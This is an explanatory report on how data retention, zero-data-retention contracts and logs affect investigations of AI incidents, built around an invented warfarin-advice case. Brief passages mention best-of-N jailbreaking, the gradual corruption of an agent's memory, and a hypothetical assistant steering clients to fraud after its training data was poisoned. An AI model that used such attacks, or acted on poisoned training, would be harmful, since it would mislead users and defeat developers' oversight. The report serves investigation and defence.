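# Deleted, unlogged and legally held records in the investigation of AI incidents

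## What does an investigator need logs for?

An AI incident is an event in which the use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. Investigating one means finding out what the system did, how often, to whom and why. For systems that converse in text, the main evidence is the stored text of the conversations. Developers delete much of that text on a schedule, largely to protect privacy, and some business customers have contracts under which the developer never stores their conversations. Courts and regulators can order a developer to stop deleting. The findings of an investigation therefore depend heavily on which records still exist when it begins.

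These systems run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. A user sends the model a prompt, and the model returns a response. Consumers mostly use an app such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, with an account and a list of saved conversations. Businesses can buy a similar app for their staff or connect their own software to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. A pharmacy chain, for example, might use an API to put a chat assistant on its website. A shopper who types into that assistant has no account with the model's developer. The developer receives the request from the chain, perhaps with no information about the shopper.

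A content log is a stored copy of what a user sent and what the model answered. Metadata are the facts about a request other than its text, such as its time, account, model version and length.

### An invented incident

On 1 March a developer releases an update to its model. From that day the model sometimes tells people who take warfarin, a blood thinner, that ibuprofen is safe for them, although the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The update goes live in the developer's own app, a pharmacy chain's assistant and a hospital group's software built on the API. On 20 April a hospital pharmacist writes to the developer about a patient on warfarin with a bleeding stomach. The patient says he started taking ibuprofen on 10 March, on the advice of the pharmacy chain's assistant.

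Microsoft warns on its security blog that many organisations have not set up their AI systems to detect abnormal outputs, so they may first hear of a problem from customers or social media.

The developer needs only one transcript to establish that the model gave the advice. The patient may have a screenshot, and the chain may have its own log. If none of these records is available, investigators can ask the model the same question again, but this is much weaker evidence because the same prompt can produce a different answer the next day and the developer may have changed the model. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT, replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months, and came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His doctors had no access to the conversation,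 so they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. That makes the man's story plausible, but the doctors could not establish what he had read or whether he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that when a reporter asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms of service.

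One transcript doesn't show the scale of the problem, so the developer needs a count of bad answers and a total to divide it by. To get the count, staff, or more likely a second model, search the content logs for questions about warfarin and painkillers and mark the wrong answers. Choosing the total is harder. The number of all requests in the exposure window, the period in which the faulty model was live, is easy to get from metadata but nearly useless by itself. If there were forty bad answers among two hundred million requests, but only 160 of those requests were about warfarin and painkillers, the rate a doctor would want to know is one in four. The developer can't calculate that rate without the texts, unless an automatic process sorted conversations by topic at the time.

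Investigators also need logs to identify the people to warn. In the developer's own app, account data connect a bad answer to an email address. For the pharmacy chain, the developer has only an API key, a code that identifies the paying customer, so the chain would have to find the shoppers itself. If the conversation texts are gone but the account data remain, the developer can list everyone who used its app in March but cannot pick out those who take warfarin, so it can only write to all of them or to none.

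The cause of an incident may lie outside the conversation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, match kinds of record to the kinds of cause they can reveal. Change logs and system documentation can reveal faults in how the developer built the system. User prompts and fetched web pages can reveal causes specific to one conversation. The model's responses, written reasoning and metadata help with both. One of their examples is xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Transcripts of those conversations would have contained the remarks, but the cause was a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message and that users normally do not see.

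The warfarin advice has at least four possible causes: the training data behind the update, the developer's system prompt, the pharmacy chain's system prompt, and a web search that returned a bad page. A record of tool calls, the requests a model makes to other software such as a search engine, would confirm or rule out the last of these. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the traces of an AI system by how fast they vanish. The full text that the model received, including instructions and retrieved documents, is near the top of the ranking and usually disappears with the request unless somebody logged it. The trained model and its training data last longest, but usually only the developer has them.

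The same paper describes a hypothetical incident in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer concludes with high confidence that poisoned training examples caused the behaviour. The firm has its logs but not the model, and reaches medium confidence about how the failure unfolded. The regulator has little beyond the outputs, learns that the developer has since updated the model, and cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in its inputs. These confidence levels are illustrative, not measured, but the pharmacy chain would be in much the same position as the firm.

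On 24 April the developer withdraws the update. To show that this solved the problem, it needs logs from before and after the withdrawal, both marked by the same method. Microsoft recommends sustained monitoring under varied conditions, since one good answer proves little about a system whose answers vary. If the earlier texts have expired, the developer has no baseline for comparison. If it kept the withdrawn version, it could run that version on test questions, but the resulting error rate would apply only to those questions, which may differ from what people actually asked.

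### The records and who holds them

| Record | Contents | Usual holder | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content log | Prompts and responses, sometimes tool calls | Developer or cloud provider; the business customer, if it keeps one | Whether it happened, how often, part of the cause |
| Metadata | Time, account, model version, length, request counts | Developer; customers can export some of it | Total traffic, who used the model and when |
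| Classifier results | Scores or labels from automatic checks | Developer | How many conversations a given check flagged |
| Application state | Files, threads and batch jobs that a feature needs | Developer | The same as a content log, for users of that feature |
| Administrative audit log | Changes to users, keys, projects and settings | Developer; customers can export it | Whether a customer's set-up changed |
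| Customers' and users' copies | Application logs, saved chats, screenshots | Customer or user | Whether it happened; with full logs, how often in that customer's traffic |

The boundaries between types of records are looser in practice. OpenAI's developer documentation describes abuse monitoring logs, which may hold prompts, responses and classifier results together. OpenAI keeps these logs to find breaches of its usage rules. It treats application state separately and has another category, "system data", for account, usage and billing information that contains no customer content.

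Application state is the best substitute for a missing content log, because a saved thread contains the same words. But it covers only people who used a feature that saves content and did not delete what it saved. Classifier results are a much poorer substitute. A classifier for weapons or abuse is not designed to flag a polite question about ibuprofen, so the warfarin case may have no useful scores. When a classifier does cover the type of incident, its results can be the only record left. Under the policy in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, scores for flagged chats can stay on file for years after the chats are deleted. An investigator could then count the flags but not check whether they were right.

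Audit logs are less useful to an investigator than their name suggests. The logs described in OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* record events such as the creation of a key or a change of settings, but not requests or responses. Microsoft uses the term more broadly. It says its audit records for the assistant Copilot include who used it, when and where, and which files it drew on. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says the audit log holds an identifier for the transcript but not the text.

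A Microsoft playbook for investigators (2026) turns this "metadata-first" design into a procedure. Investigators first establish who used the system and when, then what data it opened, and only then weigh the security alerts. This suits a data leak, where the list of opened files is a large part of the answer, but it helps little with bad medical advice, where the harm comes from the wording of the response.

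Customers sometimes hold records that the developer lacks. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that when the model operates a computer in the customer's environment, the screenshots and files stay there. When a business uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon handles the data under its own retention rules. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises organisations to keep prompts, outputs, tool calls, retrieval queries and the identity behind each interaction. It argues that without these records no one can establish what happened, when it began or how far it spread. The claim about what happened is too strong, since a patient's screenshot can be enough to show that, but the claim about how far it spread is sound.

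For text that is too sensitive to keep in full, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests storing a redacted version, or a hash of the prompt together with the time, user and model. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it generally can't be turned back into that text. If the patient produces his prompt word for word, an investigator can compute its hash and look for a match. But the investigator can't search the hashes for other people who asked about warfarin.

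Complaints may also preserve transcripts that would otherwise be deleted, because Anthropic keeps the data connected with a thumbs-down or a bug report for years. Investigators can use these transcripts to find examples of dangerous answers, but not to estimate how often they occur, because users report only the ones they notice.

### Why a total can outlive every text

Developers charge API customers largely by the token, a fragment of a word, so they count usage whether or not they keep the text. A sample record in OpenAI's *How to use the Usage API and Cost API* covers about six and a half hours of January 2025 and lists 470 requests, 141,201 input tokens and 9,756 output tokens, but includes none of the text. Developers use such counts for billing, and the counts reveal little about any conversation, so the business and privacy reasons for deleting text apply less strongly to them.

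According to OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs*, customers can break the figures down by model, user, project and API key, and can export them for the past calendar year. The same page warns that when several applications share a key, the total alone may not identify which of them sent a request. Nor does the number of requests give the number of people or conversations, since one patient can send twenty requests. The warfarin investigators can use these counts to learn how many requests reached the faulty version on 10 March, long after the text from that day is gone, but not how many of those requests concerned warfarin.

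### A clock that starts before the complaint

The retention window is the time a log stays in storage before automatic deletion. Under a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, the developer does not store a customer's prompts and responses after answering, with stated exceptions. A legal hold suspends normal deletion because the data may be evidence in a legal dispute.

The retention period for each text starts when the user sends it, before anyone knows there is an incident. If the period is thirty days, which is common for API traffic, the developer's copy of the patient's conversation of 10 March expires on 9 April, eleven days before the pharmacist writes to complain. The developer's lawyers expect a lawsuit and impose a legal hold on 24 April. The hold preserves the remaining texts but cannot recover those from 1 to 24 March, which cover 24 of the 55 days in the exposure window. Four days'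 worth of those texts expired between the complaint and the hold.

Logs are more likely to expire before anyone investigates when harm builds up slowly. In the bromide case, the man went to hospital three months after changing his diet, so a log kept for thirty days would have expired about two months before any doctor saw him. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and tool calls. An attacker can corrupt an agent's memory gradually, and even a log kept for six months may expire before anyone notices. Microsoft concedes that privacy defaults such as minimal logging and short retention "narrow the forensic record", and advises organisations to decide before an incident how to balance privacy against the needs of an investigation.

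The developer finishes its report in June. It confirms the patient's case from his screenshot and the pharmacy chain's log. For API customers on ordinary terms, it gives an error rate from 25 March onwards, based on 40 wrong answers to 160 questions about warfarin and painkillers. For the first 24 days, it has only the number of requests, and it assumes that people asked similar questions and the model answered them similarly. It can search the saved conversations in its own app, except those that users have deleted. The hospital group had a ZDR contract, so the developer can state how many requests the group sent to the faulty model but must ask the group whether anyone kept the answers.

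## How long do AI developers normally keep conversations?

OpenAI and Anthropic normally delete the text of API requests within thirty days, but they keep chats saved in their consumer apps until the user deletes them. Google deletes saved consumer chats after eighteen months by default. Whether a conversation still exists after three months therefore depends mainly on the product and its settings.

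| Service | Default retention | What starts the countdown | Date of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chats | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | The user deletes the chat or the account | November 2026 |
| ChatGPT, temporary chats | Up to 30 days | The chat itself | November 2026 |
| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | Indefinite; Enterprise owners can set 90 days or more | A user's deletion or the owner's setting | May 2026 |
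| OpenAI API | Abuse monitoring log up to 30 days; application state varies by feature | The request | Late 2026 |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Until deleted, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years without identifying details if the user allows training | The user's deletion | Autumn 2025 |
| Claude Enterprise | Indefinite; owners can set 30 days or more | A user's deletion or the owner's setting | Undated |
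| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | The request or response | June 2026 |
| Anthropic's most capable models ("Covered Models") | At least 30 days | The request or response | 9 June 2026 |
| Gemini app, saved chats | 18 months; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | The chat itself | May 2026 |
| Gemini app, temporary chats | 72 hours | The chat itself | May 2026 |
| Gemini API, paid | 55 days | The request | December 2024 |

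These are defaults, and the companies keep some conversations longer, for example when the law requires it or an automatic check flags a breach of the usage rules.

### Chats in a consumer app

Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat has no expiry date, whether or not it is archived. When the user deletes it, it disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI schedules permanent deletion within thirty days. OpenAI may still have the text during that time, so a legal hold could preserve it, but the user can't get the chat back, even through OpenAI's support staff. Closing the account starts the same process, according to OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap (2025), in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*.

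OpenAI may keep a chat after the user deletes it if the company has already de-identified it, by removing names and other details that could point to a person, and detached it from the account. An investigator could count wrong answers in such chats but could not warn the people who received them. Files saved to a user's ChatGPT library also remain after the chat is deleted. If the warfarin patient had used ChatGPT, uploaded a list of his medicines and saved it to his library, deleting the chat would not have removed the list.

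People open a temporary chat to keep a conversation out of their history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to thirty days for safety purposes, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. A user who leaves without saving the chat can't reopen it, so OpenAI may then have the only copy.

Google's equivalent lasts 72 hours. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* gives the same limit for every chat of a user who has switched off the "Keep Activity" setting. Human reviewers read some of the other chats, and Google keeps these for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes the originals. It also keeps some metadata, such as how often a person uses Gemini, until the user deletes their Google account.

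Before Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025, it trained models on consumer chats only if the user had opted in. Under the new terms it could use the chats unless the user opted out, as Wheeler (2025) recorded in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in the terms of online services. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. For those who allowed training, Anthropic extended retention to five years, but only for chats they started or resumed afterwards. It gave safety as one reason, saying the data would help it detect scams and abuse.

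Anthropic wrote that users who do not allow training on their chats would keep the "existing 30-day data retention period". According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the thirty days begin only when the user deletes a chat, so an undeleted chat can be kept for longer. If users allow training, Anthropic keeps de-identified copies of their chats in its training systems for five years. Those copies might reveal a slow-building problem that a thirty-day log would miss, but only among users who allowed training.

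### Workspaces for staff

Chat apps that businesses buy for their employees usually keep conversations indefinitely. OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025) lists this as the default for ChatGPT Business and Enterprise. OpenAI does not automatically delete an employee's chats when the employee leaves. Its *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace* explains that the chats stay for as long as the workspace's policy allows but do not pass to the workspace's owner.

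An administrator can erase far more than any single user. On Claude Enterprise, an owner can limit retention to as little as thirty days, and Anthropic schedules everything older for permanent deletion once the owner saves the change. The deletion process runs daily and may take several days if there is a lot of data. If a hospital had set a thirty-day limit on 15 April simply to tidy up, staff chats from the first half of March would probably have been gone by the time its pharmacist complained about the warfarin advice on the 20th.

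Administrators can also help an investigation. OpenAI's business terms once let only users view their conversations, but newer wording quoted by the website Somantix Ledger lets administrators view, export and delete them. Google lets an organisation's administrator choose the retention settings for work and school accounts, and employees may be unable to see how long their chats are kept.

Retention periods can vary widely even for the same tool. By default, Anthropic stores transcripts of local sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool, for six years in its Compliance API, which lets businesses retrieve records of their staff's use. Anthropic's *Data usage* gives thirty days as the standard for commercial users of Claude Code. Another copy stays on the programmer's own machine, also for thirty days unless the programmer changes the setting.

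### OpenAI's API, feature by feature

OpenAI creates abuse monitoring logs for API use by default and keeps them for up to thirty days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Some features are exceptions, such as audio transcription, for which OpenAI lists no retention. If a clinic's dictation software sent a recording to that service and the model transcribed the wrong dose, the clinic would need its own copy of the recording to prove the error.

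Application state follows a separate schedule, which depends on how the customer's programmers built their software:

- Chat Completions, a basic way to send a prompt and get an answer, normally stores no application state, so the abuse monitoring log is OpenAI's only copy.
- The Responses API stores responses for at least thirty days by default, but programmers can switch this off. In "background mode", where the software collects the answer later, that leaves a copy for roughly ten minutes.
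- Conversations, assistant threads, uploaded files, batch jobs and test sets stay until the customer deletes them. After a customer deletes a thread, OpenAI takes another thirty days to remove it from its servers.

The pharmacy chain's programmers chose one of these options long before the faulty update, and that choice may have determined what evidence would exist in June. If they used Chat Completions, OpenAI would have deleted its copy of the patient's conversation before the pharmacist complained, whereas the chain could still retrieve a stored conversation in the summer. If the model had also consulted an outside tool, such as a drug database, the tool's operator would hold that part of the exchange under its own rules.

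### Does Anthropic keep ordinary API traffic?

Anthropic's API documentation of late 2026 states that conversation content "is not retained by default", except for Covered Models, Anthropic's term for models capable enough to carry extra conditions. But Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* calls thirty days "standard data retention" and mentions organisations that already keep data for that long.

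Under its commercial policy, Anthropic automatically deletes API inputs and outputs within thirty days of receiving or generating them, so an ordinary customer's traffic does leave a temporary log. The puzzling sentence comes from a list of promises about features that need their own storage, such as batch jobs, which Anthropic keeps for 29 days, and files, which it keeps until the customer deletes them or they expire. In an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic introduced the same list with "For these features", which made the limited scope clearer. The late 2026 version refers readers to the commercial policy for standard retention. Anthropic also distinguishes ZDR from its default approach, which would make little sense if it stored nobody's conversations.

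In an older, undated version of its policy, Anthropic promised to delete business customers' text within 28 days. The standard limit had risen to 30 days by November 2025 and was the same in June 2026.

From 9 June 2026, customers with ZDR contracts had to accept thirty-day retention to use Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 or later Covered Models. Anthropic has since authorised some exceptions. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that nothing changed for other customers. A ZDR customer can switch retention on for one workspace, but only requests sent afterwards are logged, so doing this in response to an incident will not recover anything from before the switch.

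Thirty days is the maximum for ordinary API traffic, so Anthropic could delete a text after a week without breaking its promise. For Covered Models, it is the minimum. The warfarin example is based on every text lasting the full thirty days, so the real loss could be larger.

A business can also buy access to Claude through a cloud company. Anthropic handles the data itself when the customer uses Microsoft Foundry, but Google's retention rules apply to the version of Claude that Google manages, and Amazon's apply to Claude on Amazon Bedrock. For its own models, Google announced that from 13 December 2024 it would keep logs of paying Gemini API customers' prompts and responses for 55 days. The programmer Simon Willison, who quoted the notice, thought the previous period was 30 days but had trouble finding it in writing.

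### The case for deleting

The simplest argument for short retention is that nobody can steal or leak text that no longer exists. If traffic is steady, a developer with a thirty-day window holds about a twelfth of the text it would hold with a one-year window, so a thief who copied all of it would get that much less. Short retention also leaves less for lawyers to obtain. Google's notice mentioned legal and regulatory disclosures as a use for the 55-day logs, and Willison took this to mean that somebody might be able to subpoena them. VentureBeat advised companies' security officers to treat legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents, as a separate risk.

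Some users also have professional duties of secrecy. A lawyer who pastes a client's contract into a chatbot, or a doctor who describes a patient, creates a copy at a company that the client or patient never chose. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an "AI privilege", modelled on the legal protection for what people tell their lawyers. VentureBeat thought it uncertain whether courts or lawmakers would accept the idea. Without such a privilege, early deletion is one of the few protections a developer can offer. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that business customers complained that the requirement made it hard to use Anthropic's best models with sensitive information.

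People who delete a chat reasonably expect it to be erased. Lightcap argued that indefinite retention would break the privacy commitments OpenAI had made to its users. He was defending the company in a lawsuit, which gave it other reasons to want to keep less data, but his point still holds. Data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should keep only what it needs for a stated purpose, is another reason not to keep chats indefinitely, and it has legal force in Europe. Anthropic applies a version of this principle to its API, promising to store only what each feature technically needs.

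These arguments are strong against keeping everything for ever, but much weaker as a defence of thirty days in particular, since the companies themselves choose periods from 72 hours to eighteen months for different products. The companies also don't delete the most intimate material first. They keep a consumer's chats about illness or divorce by default, but delete a pharmacy chain's API traffic within a month. One justification is that the consumer can see and delete the saved chats, whereas a shopper who used the pharmacy's assistant may not know that the developer has a copy.

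Competition also pushes developers towards shorter retention periods. In a risk report that Axios quoted in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that customers had "come to expect zero retention". It expected its retention rule for the most capable models to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. It went ahead because it considered the logs essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests.

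### Thirty days against the time it takes to notice

OpenAI and Google keep API logs mainly to catch abuse, which helps to explain why they keep them so briefly. An abuser's requests go straight to the developer, which can flag them automatically the same day. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. A month of logs gives a developer a reasonable chance of seeing such a pattern.

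Reports of harm from bad advice take longer to reach the developer. The patient has to fall ill, see a doctor and mention the chatbot, and then somebody has to write to the company. In the warfarin case, this took 41 days from the conversation. A developer with a thirty-day window would have had to impose its legal hold by 31 March, almost three weeks before anyone complained, to save every API text since the faulty update of 1 March. With Google's 55 days, the texts of 1 March would have lasted until 25 April, so the hold of 24 April would have preserved them.

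If the patient had asked his question in a consumer app instead, a temporary Gemini chat would have been deleted after three days, and a temporary ChatGPT chat within thirty. A saved chat in either app would still have been there when the pharmacist wrote, unless the patient had deleted it or, in Gemini, switched off Keep Activity. Even in the bromide case, the conversation could still have been in the man's account if he had saved it.

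## What survives when a customer has zero data retention?

Under a zero data retention contract, the developer normally keeps a record that a request took place but not its text. The text may still exist if an automatic check flagged it or the customer's software used a feature that needs storage. The customer may also have its own copy. The hospital group in the warfarin case had such a contract throughout the 55 days the faulty model was live.

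### One request from a hospital ward

On 12 March a nurse asks the hospital group's software whether a patient on warfarin can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The software sends the question to the developer along with the group's API key. Classifiers, which sort text into categories such as weapons or self-harm, check the request. The model answers, and the developer counts the tokens for the bill. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer does not keep the log it would keep for an ordinary customer.

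Checks on customers with zero data retention (ZDR) have to work quickly and without context. OpenAI's existing checks for these customers judge each interaction individually, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic promises not to store prompts or responses "at rest" after returning the response, so text can pass through working memory but should not reach permanent storage. Anthropic now calls this arrangement "Legacy ZDR" because it has introduced another version in which the customer stores the data.

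The model tells the nurse that ibuprofen is safe. No classifier flags the answer, and the developer keeps no lasting copy of it, so there is no copy for its legal hold of 24 April to preserve. The 2025 court order against OpenAI also excluded zero data retention traffic.

### What the developer may still have

| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Usage and billing records | Kept | Kept |
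| Classifier results | At least a limited signal when a check finds a risk | Kept |
| Flagged content | Images that may show child sexual abuse | Prompts and responses, up to 2 years |
| Caches | Up to 24 hours | Until the cache expires, usually within a day |
| Batch jobs | Until the customer deletes them | 29 days |
| Uploaded files | Until deleted or expired | Until deleted or expired |
| Data from code containers | Until the container expires or the customer deletes it | Up to 30 days |
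| Sessions of agents that the developer hosts | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |

OpenAI confirms that its administrative audit logs also continue under ZDR. Investigators could use them to help establish when a customer changed its settings, if the customer had switched the logs on.

Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI's position is less clear. It promises to exclude "customer content" from the abuse monitoring logs of ZDR customers, but does not specify whether it also excludes classifier outputs, which it describes as metadata derived from customer content. In its August 2026 announcement, OpenAI wrote that its existing systems send it a signal about the type of activity when they identify a risk, which suggests that it can count at least some flags.

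OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material when a customer submits them. It keeps suspect images for manual review, even under zero data retention, because the law requires it to report such material.

When many requests begin with the same long instructions, the developer can cache the numbers that the model calculated while reading those instructions, instead of calculating them again each time. OpenAI may keep these numbers, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model. Anthropic holds them in memory. Google may also write them to disk, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, but deletes them within 24 hours and lets customers switch this off. The pharmacist complained 39 days after the nurse's question, so no cache would have helped the investigation.

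### Traffic that falls outside the contract

The longest-lasting copies come from features that ZDR does not cover, such as batch jobs and uploaded files. Anthropic generally doesn't block a ZDR customer from using an excluded feature, so a programmer can put data outside the contract without noticing.

This mistake is easy to make with web search. Versions of Anthropic's search tool dated 9 February 2026 or later run code to filter the results, and the container in which the code runs can retain data for up to thirty days. Programmers who want ZDR to apply must turn off the filtering. If the hospital's software had used the newer tool with its default settings, the legal hold might have preserved container data from 25 March onwards. Those data could help establish whether a bad search result caused the warfarin advice.

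When a customer lets Gemini consult Google Search, Google stores the queries for up to three days without linking them to the customer. When Gemini uses Google Maps, Google stores prompts and output for thirty days. Customers can't switch off this storage while they use either feature.

Staff can also use accounts or tools that the contract doesn't cover. Anthropic's ZDR does not cover the Claude chat app for businesses or the company's web console, where a programmer might paste the nurse's question to test the software. Anthropic warns that sessions in Claude Code, its programming tool, fall outside ZDR if a developer signs in with a personal account or uses another organisation's key. Anthropic also has to enable ZDR separately for each organisation that a company sets up, and OpenAI lets customers choose their controls for each project. Investigators therefore need to know which accounts,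 projects and features the hospital group's software used, as well as whether the group had ZDR.

### What flags do to a count

When Anthropic's automatic systems flag a conversation, the company may keep the text for up to two years, even under zero data retention. For commercial customers in general, it may keep the classifier scores of flagged conversations for up to seven years. These records help an investigation if the classifier was looking for the harm in question. An investigator studying attempts to get help with a weapon would have the flagged conversations and could check whether the flags were right, but the records of any attempts the classifier missed would be gone.

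For other harms, the surviving text can mislead investigators. Suppose the hospital group sent 80 questions about warfarin and painkillers, and the model answered 20 of them wrongly. A self-harm classifier flagged three of the questions because they mentioned an overdose. If the model answered all three correctly, an investigator who relies on the surviving text will find no errors. If it answered one of them wrongly, the error rate will appear to be one in three, when it was actually one in four. Neither result is a good guide to the other 77 questions, because the classifier picked conversations that mentioned overdoses, which may differ from ordinary questions about a sore knee.

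Even a well-designed classifier can fail to run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), about 50,000 people took part, and a setting meant for internal tests had switched off both the blocking and the flags. Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could scan them afterwards with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. Its staff then read 62 of the conversations with high-risk flags and found none that gave an attacker practical help. If these had been customers' conversations under ZDR, there would have been no flags and no text to scan, so Anthropic could not have done this check.

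Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not describe a general exception for flagged text, but it reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify the customer first, and may then keep text that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. Withdrawing ZDR could help OpenAI watch a customer it suspects, but it could not recover the requests that prompted the suspicion.

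### Modified Abuse Monitoring

OpenAI offers a second control, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which is easy to confuse with ZDR. Both remove customer content from the abuse monitoring logs, with the same exception for suspect images, but they treat application state differently. Modified Abuse Monitoring lets customers keep using features that save their data, while ZDR also changes how some features behave.

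Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI still stores each response from the Responses API for its usual thirty days or more by default. Under ZDR, it treats every request as an instruction not to save the response, even if the customer's software explicitly asks for it to be saved. If the hospital group had used the Responses API under Modified Abuse Monitoring, the nurse's exchange could have survived until at least 11 April, but an investigator who searched only the abuse monitoring log would have missed it.

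The two controls leave the same records for Chat Completions, which normally stores no application state. OpenAI may still store files, batch jobs and assistant threads under either control.

### Who qualifies

OpenAI and Anthropic both require customers to apply for zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI makes approved customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its rules, and for any moderation or reporting that the law requires. Anthropic reviews each organisation separately, and offers ZDR for Claude Code on its Enterprise plan only to "qualified accounts".

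Microsoft's equivalent for the OpenAI models it sells is called modified abuse monitoring, the same name as OpenAI's second control. Jha (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer that it was open to companies with an enterprise agreement or a Microsoft Customer Agreement, but not those on pay-as-you-go terms. Google doesn't require an application for its ordinary models. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* allows Google to keep suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, but exempts customers with a negotiated Master Agreement by default.

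These conditions favour large organisations with lawyers and sales contacts, so a disproportionate share of the missing text is likely to come from them. Their questions may differ from those of a small start-up.

Anthropic offers an arrangement separate from ZDR to customers, such as hospitals, that handle health information under the US privacy law HIPAA. It includes encryption, access controls and audit logging, and Anthropic tells these customers that they do not also need ZDR. The arrangement allows Anthropic to retain data, so if the hospital group had chosen it, some of the nurse's words might have survived for a time.

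Customers may also lack abuse monitoring logs because they want their content stored outside the US. OpenAI lets eligible API customers choose where it stores their content, but it requires ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for storage in Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. For Europe, it also accepts two arrangements under which it may keep some content. A Japanese company that insists on storage in Japan will therefore have none of its content in OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs, except suspect images. If a fault appeared only in Japanese answers, investigators relying on those logs could underestimate how common it was. The effect may be small, since a Japanese company can use OpenAI's global service on ordinary terms, and regional storage costs 10% more for eligible models released since March 2026.

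### When a cloud company stands in between

Many businesses use a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft rather than through its developer. In data protection law, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf is called the data processor. Which company that is depends on the exact product, and products with similar names can have different arrangements.

| Product | Who handles the data | Text that company may keep |
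|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | As for Anthropic's own API |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | None for Claude Opus 4.8; up to 30 days for the Fable models |
| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | For most models, flagged traffic for up to 30 days |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | As for Anthropic's own API |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Up to 30 days for the Fable and Mythos models |
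| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Retained content, including flagged text |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | A sample, if checks find signs of abuse |

The developer may therefore have no text even when the customer never asked for ZDR. If the pharmacy chain had used Claude Opus 4.8 through Bedrock, Anthropic would have had no log of the shopper's question. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, states in *Data retention* that Amazon does not retain that model's traffic, whatever setting the customer chooses. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon is allowed to keep flagged traffic from most OpenAI models on Bedrock but not to share it with OpenAI.

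Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself and promises that OpenAI has no access to customers' prompts. Microsoft may store a sample for its staff to read when its systems detect signs of abuse. For customers it has approved for modified abuse monitoring, it stores nothing for this purpose and relies on automatic checks at the time of the request. Microsoft concedes that detection "may be less accurate" without human review.

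Evidence from Claude in Foundry can be split between Microsoft and Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that if the customer chooses hosting on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, flagged prompts and responses stay there for Anthropic to review. Classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems. Each response carries two request numbers that support staff can use to find the request in both companies' records. An investigation could be much easier if the customer saved these numbers.

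InfoQ (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, does not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because Anthropic remains the data processor.

Investigators must also check which rules applied on the date of the request. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* required customers to let Amazon share their Claude Fable 5 prompts and responses with Anthropic. By November, Amazon was keeping the text and reviewing it itself. The rules on Google Cloud are less clear. Google still tells customers they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but Anthropic writes that retained data "stays in GCP" (Google's cloud), so an investigator would have to ask both companies.

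### The customer's own copy

The hospital group is well placed to keep a log. Anthropic doesn't let ZDR customers call its API from a web browser, so a web application has to send its requests through the customer's own server. That server handles every question and answer, and a few lines of code could save them. The answer might also be in the patient's medical record, if the nurse pasted it there.

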